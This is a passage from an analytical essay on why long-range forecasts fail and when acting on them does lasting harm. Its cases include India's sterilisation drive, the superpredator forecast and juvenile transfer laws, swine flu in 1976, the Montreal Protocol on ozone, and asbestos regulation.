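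Institutions may want a particular answer, as China's birth planning agency did when it kept warning of a rebound in births. Craig and colleagues say that the US Atomic Energy Commission designed a 1962 electricity demand forecast to sell nuclear plants. But the Commission's projection that year of nuclear capacity in 1980 turned out too low. A forecaster's stake in the result is a good reason to check the forecast, but it does not alone show that the forecast is wrong.

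Finally, long-range forecasters get slow feedback. The doomsday formula still roughly matched the world's population twenty years after its reasoning had failed. By the time a 25-year forecast can be checked, the decision it informed is long past and its author may have retired. Forecasters could at least study their predecessors, but Koomey, Craig and colleagues complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003) that they rarely do.

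### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the problem can never be solved. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

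A forecaster cannot fully predict what scientists will discover next year, because that would require knowing the discovery now, and then it would not be next year's discovery. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons reasoned that Britain must decline as it used up its cheap coal, but he did not foresee how much oil would change the country's choices. Hubbert could not include modern shale drilling in his curve for the same reason.

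The argument is sound, but it rules out less than it may seem to. A forecaster can expect a discovery without being able to make it. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected cheap worldwide communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", although they could not have built the internet. New inventions also take years to spread, so much of the technology that will matter in ten years already exists. Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. We also cannot tell from the argument which way a forecast will be wrong, since new knowledge can create dangers as well as remove them.

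### Hidden uncertainty

Analysts should report unavoidable uncertainty, but the economist Charles Manski argues that they often don't, and calls the result "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws. In March 2010 it told Congress that health-care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. The true effect depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to a complicated law, which nobody could predict precisely.

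Congress wants one number from the Office, and everyone has agreed to treat it as certain, so Manski does not accuse the Office of dishonesty. But stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise and less believable, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The remedy is to begin with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts, report the wide range they allow, and then show how each further assumption narrows it. For example, assuming that American energy use would grow by between 1 and 3.6 percent a year from 1972 gives a range of 99 to 201 exajoules for 2000. A utility that saw this range would know that its need for new plants depended almost entirely on which growth rate it believed.

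A single number does not remove politicians' uncertainty, and it makes them less likely to prepare for being wrong. Officials commonly object that politicians will not use a range, which may be true of some. President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist that ranges were for cattle. A more serious problem is that analysts can make the range too narrow. Dozens of forecasts from the 1970s disagreed widely about energy use in 2000, yet the actual figure was at the very bottom of their spread. An analyst in 1972 might well have dismissed 1 percent growth in energy use as absurd.

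### What forecasters can do well

Craig and colleagues borrow four conditions that a model must meet to deserve high confidence. People must be able to observe the system being modeled, its structure must stay the same over time, it must not depend on conditions outside the model, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, but energy use and most other subjects of public policy change in structure and depend on outside conditions.

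Some parts of these subjects are more predictable. In the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley already had an air conditioner, so state officials reasoned that air conditioning could not keep adding to electricity demand as it had before. They correctly expected growth to slow. This was a fairly safe inference, although people could have bought bigger houses or kept them colder. California's later forecasts of peak demand were also generally within 5 percent of actual demand. They did not prevent the power cuts of 2000 and 2001, which resulted from drought, plant shutdowns and a badly designed market.

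Population by age is probably the best case. If $N_a$ people are now aged $a$, the number aged $a+t$ after $t$ years is

$$N_{a+t} = sN_a + M,$$

where $s$ is the share who survive and $M$ is net migration. In a rich country, more than 99 percent of ten-year-olds will live to be twenty. A government that counts its ten-year-olds today therefore knows roughly how many twenty-year-olds it will have in ten years, unless migration is large. It knows much less about the number of five-year-olds, because none of them have been born yet. In general, a forecast $t$ years ahead is reliable for people who will be older than $t$, and depends on future births for everyone younger.

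That also explains why forecasts of total population look so accurate. The 1980 forecast was that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. A later estimate put the 2000 population at 6.06 billion.

The forecast total was only about 5 percent too high, but the forecast increase, 2.25 billion instead of 1.96 billion, was about 15 percent too high. Most of the people in the total were already alive when the forecasters made their calculation. A government planning schools and maternity wards needs to know how many people will be born, and should expect a much larger error in that number than in the total.

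## When does acting on a wrong forecast do lasting harm?

The worst lasting harm came from policies that governments forced on people and could not undo, and that were of little use if the forecast proved wrong, such as India's sterilisation drive. France's reactors were just as hard to undo, but they turned out to be useful. A wrong forecast only partly explains the harm, though, because sterilising people by force would have been wrong even if the predicted famine had come.

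### Eight policies compared

In the table below, a policy is reversible if the government could have roughly restored the earlier situation at modest cost, which is harder than repealing a law. A policy is compulsory if people had to do more than pay taxes or electricity bills. A review date is a date set in advance when officials must renew the policy or let it lapse.

| Policy | Reversible? | Compulsory? | Who bore the loss? | Useful if the forecast failed? | Review date? | Rival forecasts heard? |
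|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's sterilisation drive | No | Often | Mostly poor men and their families | No | No | Hardly, under censorship |
| China's one-child policy | The rule, but not its effects | Yes | Women, unregistered children, parents whose only child died | Slightly | Loosely, after about 30 years | Yes, but rejected |
| US synthetic fuels programme | Mostly | No | Taxpayers | Hardly | No | Late |
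| US ethanol mandate | The rule, but ploughed land only slowly | For fuel companies | Buyers of fuel and corn | Uncertain | No, but yearly adjustments | Unclear |
| Washington State's reactors | No | Small utilities felt pressure | Bondholders and electricity customers | One reactor of five | No | Mainly in Seattle |
| France's reactors | No | No | The state utility and its customers | Yes | No | Late |
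| Plutonium separation | No | No | Taxpayers, and anyone at risk if it is stolen | Very little | No | Unclear |
| US missile build-up | Partly | No | Taxpayers | Partly | Yearly budgets | Yes |

India and China stand out because their governments acted directly on people's bodies, and those people could not refuse. The ethanol mandate is compulsory too, but it applies to companies, which can pass on the cost, go to court or lobby Congress.

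Compulsion also removes a way of finding out that a forecast is wrong. Seattle could decline to join the last two Washington reactors, which gave it a reason to check the demand forecast and a way to limit its losses. A villager in Uttawar who already had the number of children he wanted could not refuse when the police arrived.

Repealing a law often leaves its effects in place. For example, any coal plant that a utility built because of the American ban on gas could outlast the ban by decades.

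Review dates and rival forecasts seem to have helped less than one might hope. China's one-child policy lasted longer than its planned 30 years, partly because the agency that supplied the evidence depended on the policy. American intelligence agencies openly disagreed about Soviet missiles, yet the government built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A review probably helps only if the reviewers have no stake in the answer and someone has the power to stop the programme.

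### The French counterexample

Irreversibility alone does not make a policy harmful. France's reactors were not a disaster even though demand fell far short of the forecast, because they could replace oil and coal plants, whereas India's sterilisations had no comparable second use.

Irreversibility may even have helped France, because being able to change course is valuable only if the later decision is better than the first. Oil became cheap in the mid-1980s. If the government could have recovered its money by scrapping reactors, it might have done so, and the country might then have burned more fossil fuel for decades.

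The favourable verdict on France depends partly on hindsight, however, because the climate benefit was largely luck. In 1986, when France had more reactors than it needed and oil was cheap, someone filling in the table might have answered "partly" instead of "yes".

Eight cases are also too few to show how much each feature contributed. Leaving aside who bore the loss, the other five features can combine in $2^5 = 32$ ways if each is a yes or no, and India and China share many of the bad features. We chose all eight cases because their forecasts failed, so we cannot use the table to estimate how often compulsory or irreversible policies turn out well. Trying the same questions on a case from another field helps, although the next case is also famous because it went wrong.

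### The superpredator forecast

In November 1995 John DiIulio, a political scientist at Princeton, published a magazine article called *The Coming of the Super-Predators*. He warned of "tens of thousands" of boys who would kill, rape and rob without remorse. By 2005, he wrote, the number of males aged 14 to 17 would rise by about 25 percent overall and by 50 percent among Black Americans.

His figures relied on a study of about 10,000 boys born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia. Some 6 percent of them had committed five or more offences before turning 18, and these boys accounted for over half of the group's serious crimes. DiIulio's former teacher James Q. Wilson applied that share to the 500,000 extra teenage boys he expected by 2000, which gave 30,000 more "murderers, rapists, and muggers". DiIulio later applied it to all boys under 18, whose number was due to rise by 4.5 million by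 2010:

$$0.06 \times 4{,}500{,}000 = 270{,}000.$$

Franklin Zimring, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the flaws in this calculation in *Crying Wolf Over Teen Demons*, published in the Los Angeles Times in August 1996. The calculation counted babies, and more of DiIulio's superpredators in 2010 would be under 6 than over 13. The same method implied that America already had 1.9 million superpredators, almost twice the number of children referred to juvenile court in a year. The Philadelphia researchers had also counted police contacts for any cause, so many of the 6 percent had never been violent.

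James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, made a more careful forecast in *Trends in Juvenile Violence* (1996), a report to the US attorney general. The report showed that the rate at which teenagers aged 14 to 17 committed murder had risen from 7.0 per 100,000 in 1985 to 19.1 in 1994. Fox estimated that there were nearly 4,000 teenage killers in 1994 and that, if the rate stayed the same, a 20 percent larger teenage population would mean almost 5,000 in 2005. He then went beyond this projection and forecast that the country would "likely have many more than 5,000".

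Instead, the number fell steeply. Zimring's *American Youth Violence* gives 1,073 juvenile homicide arrests for 2005. That figure isn't quite comparable with Fox's totals, which include an estimate for killers the police never identified. Zimring also reports that arrests and identified suspects under 18 fell by about two-thirds. Applying that fall to Fox's 4,000 gives about 1,300, so his forecast was nearly four times too high.

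The population forecast was roughly right, as it had been in India, but Fox was wrong about the murder rate, which matters much more. The number of killers is the rate multiplied by the number of teenagers, and between 1985 and 1994 the rate rose to 2.7 times its 1985 level while the teenage population shrank. If the rate had returned to its 1985 level, there would have been about 1,750 killers in 2005, even with 20 percent more teenagers. None of Fox's projections showed the rate falling. His "low" case kept it at the 1994 level, close to the highest on record.

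Fox's own report contained two reasons to doubt its forecast. First, criminologists had expected violence to keep falling in the late 1980s because there would be fewer young people, but it rose. Second, the number of juveniles who killed with guns had quadrupled since 1984, while the number who killed by other means had hardly changed. If a generation had lost its conscience, both numbers should have risen. The figures fit better with a temporary spread of handguns, which researchers linked to the crack cocaine trade.

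### Did the laws follow the forecast?

Juvenile courts generally confine people for shorter periods than adult courts do. Juvenile court judges traditionally decided which minors to send to adult court, but in the 1990s state legislatures made these transfers easier, often by making them automatic or leaving the decision to prosecutors. According to *Trying Juveniles as Adults*, a US Justice Department bulletin (Griffin, Addie and colleagues, 2011), 20 states had automatic transfer laws in the mid-1980s and 38 had them by 2000.

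Most of the laws that made it easier to try juveniles as adults passed too early for the superpredator forecast to have caused them. According to OJJDP, the Justice Department's office for juvenile justice, 41 states passed such laws between 1992 and 1995. DiIulio's article came out in the last weeks of that period and Fox's report after it, although both men had given similar warnings in speeches and interviews earlier in 1995. Griffin and colleagues attribute the laws to public concern about the rise in violent youth crime that began in 1987 and peaked in 1994. Zimring thinks the most important aim of the laws was to give prosecutors the greater power they wanted over these cases.

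The forecast could have had more influence on later laws. *State Legislative Responses to Violent Juvenile Crime* (Torbet and Szymanski, 1998) found that 25 states changed their transfer laws in 1996–97, when arrests were already falling. Most extended transfer to more juveniles, but Hawaii and Kansas repealed their automatic exclusions. The clearest case of a politician citing the forecast was in Congress, where Representative Bill McCollum told a hearing to expect "the coming generation of 'super-predators'". As Nieman Reports recounts, he introduced the Violent Youth Predator Act of 1996, which Congress did not pass.

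The forecasters did not mainly ask for transfer laws either. Fox wanted money for schools, recreation and family support. DiIulio's guiding principle was "Build churches, not jails", though he expected that the country would need to lock up at least 150,000 juveniles, compared with nearly 58,000 in 1991.

It is also unlikely that the forecast failed because it prompted tougher laws that prevented the crime wave. Murder by people aged 18 to 24 rose and fell almost exactly in step with murder by juveniles, with a correlation of 0.95 according to Zimring. Adult courts already handled the older group, so the transfer laws can't explain why murders by that group also fell. Forty-six scholars, including DiIulio, Fox and Zimring, told the Supreme Court in 2012 that neither deterrence nor imprisonment accounted for the fall in juvenile crime (Fagan, Baskin and colleagues, 2012, *Brief of Jeffrey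 Fagan et al. as Amici Curiae*).

### How the harm lasted

The transfer laws have most of the features the table links to lasting harm. Legislatures can repeal them but cannot give back years already spent in an adult prison. The laws are compulsory, and the people they harm are too young to vote. Rival forecasts were available by 1996, when a Justice Department publication, OJJDP's *Prognosis for the Future*, set out Zimring's objections after Fox's and DiIulio's warnings. Yet Griffin and colleagues found in 2011 that states had shown little tendency to reconsider the laws, even though juvenile violence had mostly declined for seventeen years. School shootings in the late 1990s had helped keep the public afraid.

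States would have found it hard to review the laws even if they had wanted to. Griffin and colleagues found only 13 states that publicly reported how many minors they sent to adult courts. A survey of prosecutors suggests a national total of about 23,000 cases in one year around 2005, but many of their answers may have been guesses.

The harm fell disproportionately on Black teenagers. Torbet and Szymanski describe a Georgia law that, from May 1994, sent 13- to 17-year-olds accused of certain crimes to adult courts. Of the 2,400 arrests that researchers tracked under the law, about 80 percent were of Black teenagers, who made up only 34 percent of that age group. Georgia's legislature passed the law before DiIulio coined the term "superpredator", so the forecast cannot have caused those arrests.

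The laws may not have made anyone safer either. *Transfer of Juveniles to Adult Court* (Mulvey and Schubert, 2012) summarises earlier research in which transferred teenagers were more likely to commit crimes than those who stayed in the juvenile system. A simple comparison could mislead, because courts tend to transfer the more serious offenders. Mulvey and Schubert's own study suggests that transfer reduces offending for some teenagers and increases it for others.

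DiIulio admitted the error in 2001, telling the *New York Times*, "Thank God we were wrong." Pacific Standard's *Five Studies* quotes this remark and his apology for any "unintended consequences". In 2012, he and Fox filed a submission supporting two men serving life without parole for killings that took place when they were 14. The Supreme Court ruled that June that states could not make such sentences mandatory for minors. The retraction could help to change the law, but it came long after many teenagers had gone to prison.

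### A wrong forecast and a wrongful remedy

A policy can be wrong because its forecast is false, or because the remedy would be unacceptable even if the forecast were true. Washington's utilities made the first kind of mistake. Building a power station is an acceptable response to a shortage, and few people would now object to the plan if demand had doubled.

India's forced sterilisations were wrong in the second way. If the famine had come in the late 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, the police would still have had no right to round up the men of a village for surgery, and the surgery would hardly have reduced the famine. Even if each of the drive's roughly 5.5 million extra operations had prevented a birth by 1981, India's population would have been less than 1 percent smaller, and the difference would have been small children, who eat little. Grain, fertiliser and roads would have saved far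 more lives.

Someone who judges policies only by their results might reply that coercion is justified if it prevents hundreds of millions of deaths. But that argument still needs the coercion to work, and to work better than gentler measures. If $p$ is the chance of the catastrophe, $D$ is the number of deaths and $e$ is the share of them that the measure would prevent, the expected number of lives saved is

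$$p \times e \times D.$$

Forecasts of catastrophe concern its probability, $p$, and the damage it would do, $D$. When both are very large, almost any measure can seem worthwhile, and people can easily forget to ask how effective the measure would be, $e$. Sterilisation could do almost nothing to relieve a famine in the 1970s, so $e$ was close to zero, and being certain of the famine should not have made the operations more acceptable.

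The forecast would have mattered more to the justification for the transfer laws than it did to that for forced sterilisation, because a state may legitimately lock up a teenager who really is dangerous. But a judge could already send such a teenager to adult court after reviewing the individual case. DiIulio also described superpredators as unafraid of arrest or prison. If he was right, harsher sentences could keep them off the streets but would not deter them.

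Confidence that catastrophe was coming also made gentler options seem like a waste of time. Ehrlich called for compulsion "if voluntary methods fail", and when the deadline is only a few years away, it is easy to decide that they already have. DiIulio wrote that the country would have "little choice" about getting tough. Officials should have to explain why they need force, but such language shifts the burden to critics, who must explain how they would prevent the disaster.

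A forecast could also make outsiders less willing to object. Robert McNamara praised India's sterilization drive, although as president of the World Bank he was in a good position to ask how officials were meeting their targets. Forecasters also described whole groups in ways that made them easier to mistreat. The Paddocks wrote that India "can't be saved", and DiIulio described boys as predators.

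Still, people were willing to accept coercion without a forecast of catastrophe. Some of India's elite worried in 1940 about the poor outbreeding them, China was enforcing birth limits before Song Jian ran his projections, and most US states had toughened their juvenile laws before the superpredator forecast. In each case the forecast provided a respectable, numerical justification for something powerful people were already inclined to do.

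## What has waiting cost when the warning was right?

A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, and asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year there. Governments acted much sooner to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Several restricted ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1970s, when the danger was still only a theory. A government would also be wrong to discount every frightening forecast because of false alarms like the Indian famine.

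### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved it exists. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* quotes the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under that version, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The European Union's treaty bases environmental policy on the principle, and France put it in its constitution in 2005.

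The Rio version is modest. It rules out one excuse for waiting, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and it still requires a measure to be worth its cost. Stronger versions would stop an activity until its promoters proved it safe, but stopping can itself be dangerous. The US National Academies point out that caution protects people only if it doesn't use up resources they need elsewhere or create significant new risks. Paul Ehrlich overlooked both conditions when he argued that little would be lost if he was wrong about famine.

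### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics say that the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. When the European Environment Agency was preparing a 2001 book about warnings that governments had ignored, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of regulation prompted by false alarms, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner therefore looked for examples themselves in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). In 2013, the Agency published a fuller account by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

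They searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from just four publications. A case counted as genuine only if it met two conditions:

- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
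- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
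| The remedy could create another risk | 6 | Removing nitrites from cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three genuine false alarms were also American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return in force. In 1977 the government required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. Regulators also delayed approving food irradiation, which kills bacteria. Because only four of the 88 cases were genuine false alarms, Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

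### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Scientists had seen new strains appear late in one flu season and cause epidemics in the next, so officials thought they had only months to prepare. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before massive outbreaks began.

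In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. A member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. By some accounts, officials discussed this only during a break in the meeting and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus. Only four developed symptoms, all minor, and the researchers concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

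About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine. Officials suspended the programme in mid-December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Six of those people had died. The disease struck between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Among 40 million people, that means 200 to 400 cases instead of fewer than 40. Later counts reached several hundred cases, with roughly 30 deaths.

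Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter. The federal government had spent over $100 million on the programme, state and local agencies had spent $24 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits probably cost another $100 million. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion, about 17 times as much as the programme and lawsuits combined.

Hansen and Tickner don't think Ford's decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. That seems right for making the vaccine, but giving it to millions of healthy people is harder to defend, because vaccination began in October, after months without another outbreak.

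### Is fear of false alarms misplaced?

The figure of four out of 88 makes false alarms look rarer than the evidence shows. Hansen and Tickner reached a clear verdict on the danger itself in only 32 cases, of which 28 were real risks and four, or one in eight, were false alarms. Another 32 cases were unsettled. The true share of false alarms could be anywhere from 4 of 64 (6 percent), if all the unsettled cases proved to be real risks, to 36 of 64 (56 percent), if they all proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one.

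Even a precise share from these 88 cases would not show how often precaution goes wrong, because critics had picked the cases as examples of overreaction. Comparing the four false alarms with the missed warnings in the Agency's two volumes does not help either, because the editors were looking for missed warnings. Lists of failed forecasts have the same selection problem.

The second condition is also very hard to meet. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause it. By that standard, a harmless product could remain "unsettled" for decades. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to the 2007 study, Cox (2007) argued that the study had labelled dangers real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. With such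 criteria, he wrote, even a nonexistent risk could count as real.

The first condition excludes alarms that frightened the public without leading to regulation. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, objected to this in an article published by Cambridge Network. Its example was the MMR vaccine, which British parents had avoided because of a poor study linking it to autism. Children caught dangerous diseases as a result. The group wrongly claimed that Hansen and Tickner considered the evidence on the vaccine unsettled, when they had listed it among the alarms that didn't lead to regulation. Still, the objection is fair if the question is how much harm false warnings do, rather than how often regulators are fooled.

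Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their criteria so others could repeat the work. They remain confident that genuine false alarms are few. They also argue that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly and that its effects tend to be short-lived and limited to relatively few people.

That is true of swine flu, but the one-child policy lasted 35 years and affected hundreds of millions of people. The study could not have counted it, because Hansen and Tickner searched only for health and environmental cases. If they had included population, China's policy and India's sterilisation drive would probably both have met the two conditions. Hansen and Tickner could reply that neither was the kind of cost-effective environmental measure the precautionary principle recommends. That is a good defence of the principle, but it doesn't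 show that governments in general have little to fear from false alarms. The study does show that critics of health and environmental regulation often called something a false alarm without good evidence that it was harmless.

### Spray cans and a theory about chlorine

One of the 88 alleged false alarms was the destruction of the ozone layer. The chemicals responsible are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. CFCs seemed ideal because they were cheap, stable, nonflammable and nontoxic.

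In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where CFCs go after people release them. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they slowly rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2, \qquad \text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2.$$

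The chlorine atom is free again after the reaction, so it can destroy more ozone. According to Albritton's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a single chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before something removes it from the stratosphere.

Molina and Rowland called for a boycott of CFC spray cans in September 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone from CFCs, and many consumers in North America and Scandinavia joined it. A timeline by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, shows that nine months later, in June 1975, Oregon passed a ban that would take effect in 1977, and the household-products company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays.

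Federal officials were divided. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request for a national ban on CFC spray cans in July 1975, citing insufficient evidence. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Two other federal agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden also introduced bans.

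This first step would not have cost much if the theory had been wrong, because spray cans could use other propellants, some cheaper than CFCs. But it was incomplete. World emissions levelled off for about a decade, then began rising again by several percent a year as manufacturers sold CFCs for other uses.

Forecasts of ozone loss kept changing in the meantime. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of about 7 percent. Its forecast rose to about 16 percent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. A government that had waited for the forecasts to settle might well have concluded in 1984 that the danger was fading. But some governments had already started work on an international agreement. A United Nations working group met in January 1982 to develop a treaty, with UNEP's *Towards an Ozone Convention* (1981) as a background paper.

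### The hole nobody forecast

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station each spring was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator for the ozone treaty, explains in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect on ozone, then passed a threshold of about two parts per billion, after which ozone collapsed every spring. He says satellites had missed the ozone hole because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. The British team found it in routine measurements that their institute had considered ending to save money.

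Most scientists still thought the ozone hole was an anomaly and could not agree on its cause, so the diplomats who met in Montreal in September 1987 relied instead on forecasts for the next 75 years. The models predicted that the world would lose about 10 percent of its ozone if CFC emissions kept growing by 3 percent a year. If emissions stayed at their current level, the average loss would be no more than about 2 percent, but it could reach 7 percent at the latitude of Oslo.

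Waiting was risky because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. If $C$ is the amount in the atmosphere, $E$ is annual emissions and $\tau$ is the average lifetime of the gas, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = E - \frac{C}{\tau}.$$

When emissions have grown at a steady rate $g$ for a long time, the amount of gas in the atmosphere, $C$, is about $E/(g + 1/\tau)$, where $E is annual emissions and $\tau$ is the gas's lifetime. With growth of 5 percent and a lifetime of 100 years, the atmosphere holds about 17 years' worth of current emissions and loses 1 percent of that each year, or about a sixth of annual emissions. Emissions would therefore have to fall by about five-sixths just to stop the amount from rising. Every year of delay also adds gas that will remain for generations, so, as Albritton notes, a limited cut early could do more good than a drastic one later.

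The Montreal Protocol was weaker than that. It froze CFC use at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 percent by 1994 and 50 percent by 1999. But it required regular scientific reviews, and the first meeting to reconsider the limits was due in 1990. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, had presented the treaty to President Reagan as "an insurance policy".

About two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an Antarctic expedition reported high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 an international panel established that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and Asia, and that CFCs and related chemicals were the cause. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the danger. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996. Later revisions extended the list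 of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

*How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) says this phase-out began long before the science was certain. That is true of the spray-can bans and the original plan to halve CFC use. The much more expensive decision to stop making CFCs came only after measurements had confirmed the theory.

### How much damage did the treaty prevent?

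Andersen and colleagues describe the most dramatic estimate, which comes from a 2009 computer simulation of a world without the treaty. In the simulation, nearly two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065, and a person in Washington can get sunburnt in five minutes.

A Canadian government study from the late 1990s estimated that, up to 2060, the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion and avoid $459 billion in damage to farming, forests, fisheries and materials. It also estimated that the treaty would prevent 1.3 million deaths from skin cancer and 129 million cases of cataracts, but did not give these a monetary value. A later estimate is that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone. This number is higher partly because it includes people born as late as 2100.

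These estimates probably overstate the treaty's benefit, because they compare it with a world in which CFC use keeps growing and nobody reacts. Goodkind's estimate of the births that China's policy prevented had a similar weakness. Without the treaty, scientists would still have discovered in 1988 that ozone was declining, and governments would probably have responded. The benefit of acting in 1987 rather than, say, 1995 is therefore large, but smaller than the benefit of acting at all.

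The effect of the delay that did occur is easier to estimate. Andersen and colleagues cite a 2021 study estimating that if governments had responded immediately to the 1974 warning, ozone-destroying chlorine would have returned to its 1978 level about 12 years earlier than scientists now expect. The 2022 scientific assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

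### A century of asbestos

Asbestos is a fire-resistant mineral fibre that builders and shipyards used widely for insulation. Breathing in the fibres can scar the lungs and cause cancer decades later. Unlike the ozone forecasts, the early warnings about asbestos came from workers who were already ill.

| Year | Warning or action |
|---|---|
| 1898 | The factory inspector Lucy Deane reports that asbestos dust harms British workers |
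| 1930 | A British government study finds scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers examined |
| 1931 | Britain sets dust rules for some asbestos factories |
| 1955 | Richard Doll links asbestos work to lung cancer |
| 1960 | Researchers in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs |
| 1985 | Britain bans blue and brown asbestos |
| 1999 | Britain bans white asbestos |
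| 2005 | A ban takes effect across the European Union |

British officials could not claim ignorance of the dangers of asbestos, since the first warning came from one of their own inspectors. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* notes that experts recommended studies of workers' deaths between 1898 and the 1920s. Nobody monitored the workers' health systematically, although the methods of the time were good enough. Without such records, officials could mistake a lack of evidence of harm for a sign that the work was safe.

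Annual deaths from mesothelioma in Britain rose from about 150 in 1968 to more than 2,500 in some years of the 2010s. Asbestos causes 5,000 deaths a year there, and most of those not due to mesothelioma are from lung cancer or scarring of the lungs. The World Health Organization estimates that deaths from asbestos worldwide exceed 200,000 a year.

Earlier action would not have prevented all these deaths. Some uses of asbestos had no good substitute in 1930, and fireproofing with it also saved lives. But British imports peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, so most of the people dying now breathed in the fibres long after the 1930 study. If earlier controls had prevented only half the deaths, they would have saved 25,000 lives a decade in Britain at the present rate.

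The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989. A court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. The agency did not ban white asbestos, the last type still in use in the country, until 2024. Hansen and Tickner argue that legal requirements like this one make regulators more careful to avoid false alarms than missed warnings, and their argument seems right in this case.

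Governments acted faster on ozone than on asbestos, even though the evidence was more speculative, partly because the politics were easier. Shoppers could buy a different deodorant, and damage to the ozone layer threatened everyone. The people who breathed asbestos were mostly workers, and by the time they fell ill, their employers had been selling the product for decades.

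## How can one choose when the forecast may be wrong in either direction?

A government that doubts a warning can err by paying for protection nobody needed or by leaving people exposed to a real danger. Which mistake is worse depends on what protection costs, how much damage delay adds, and whether anyone will learn more in the meantime. A small early measure can work better than either full protection or waiting, but only if officials notice the warning signs and respond. London's plan for its flood defences takes this approach, and it may already be behind schedule.

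### A threat that may not be real

Suppose a threat has a 50 percent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, it does $100 billion of damage. Full protection prevents all of the damage but costs $40 billion, and the government can't get the money back if the threat turns out to be imaginary.

Never acting costs 50 on average, and acting now costs 40 whatever happens. The government could also wait for proof and pay for protection only if the threat is real. If $p$ is the chance that the threat is real, $C$ is the cost of protection and $d$ is the extra damage that delay causes, the average cost of waiting is

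$$p(C + d).$$

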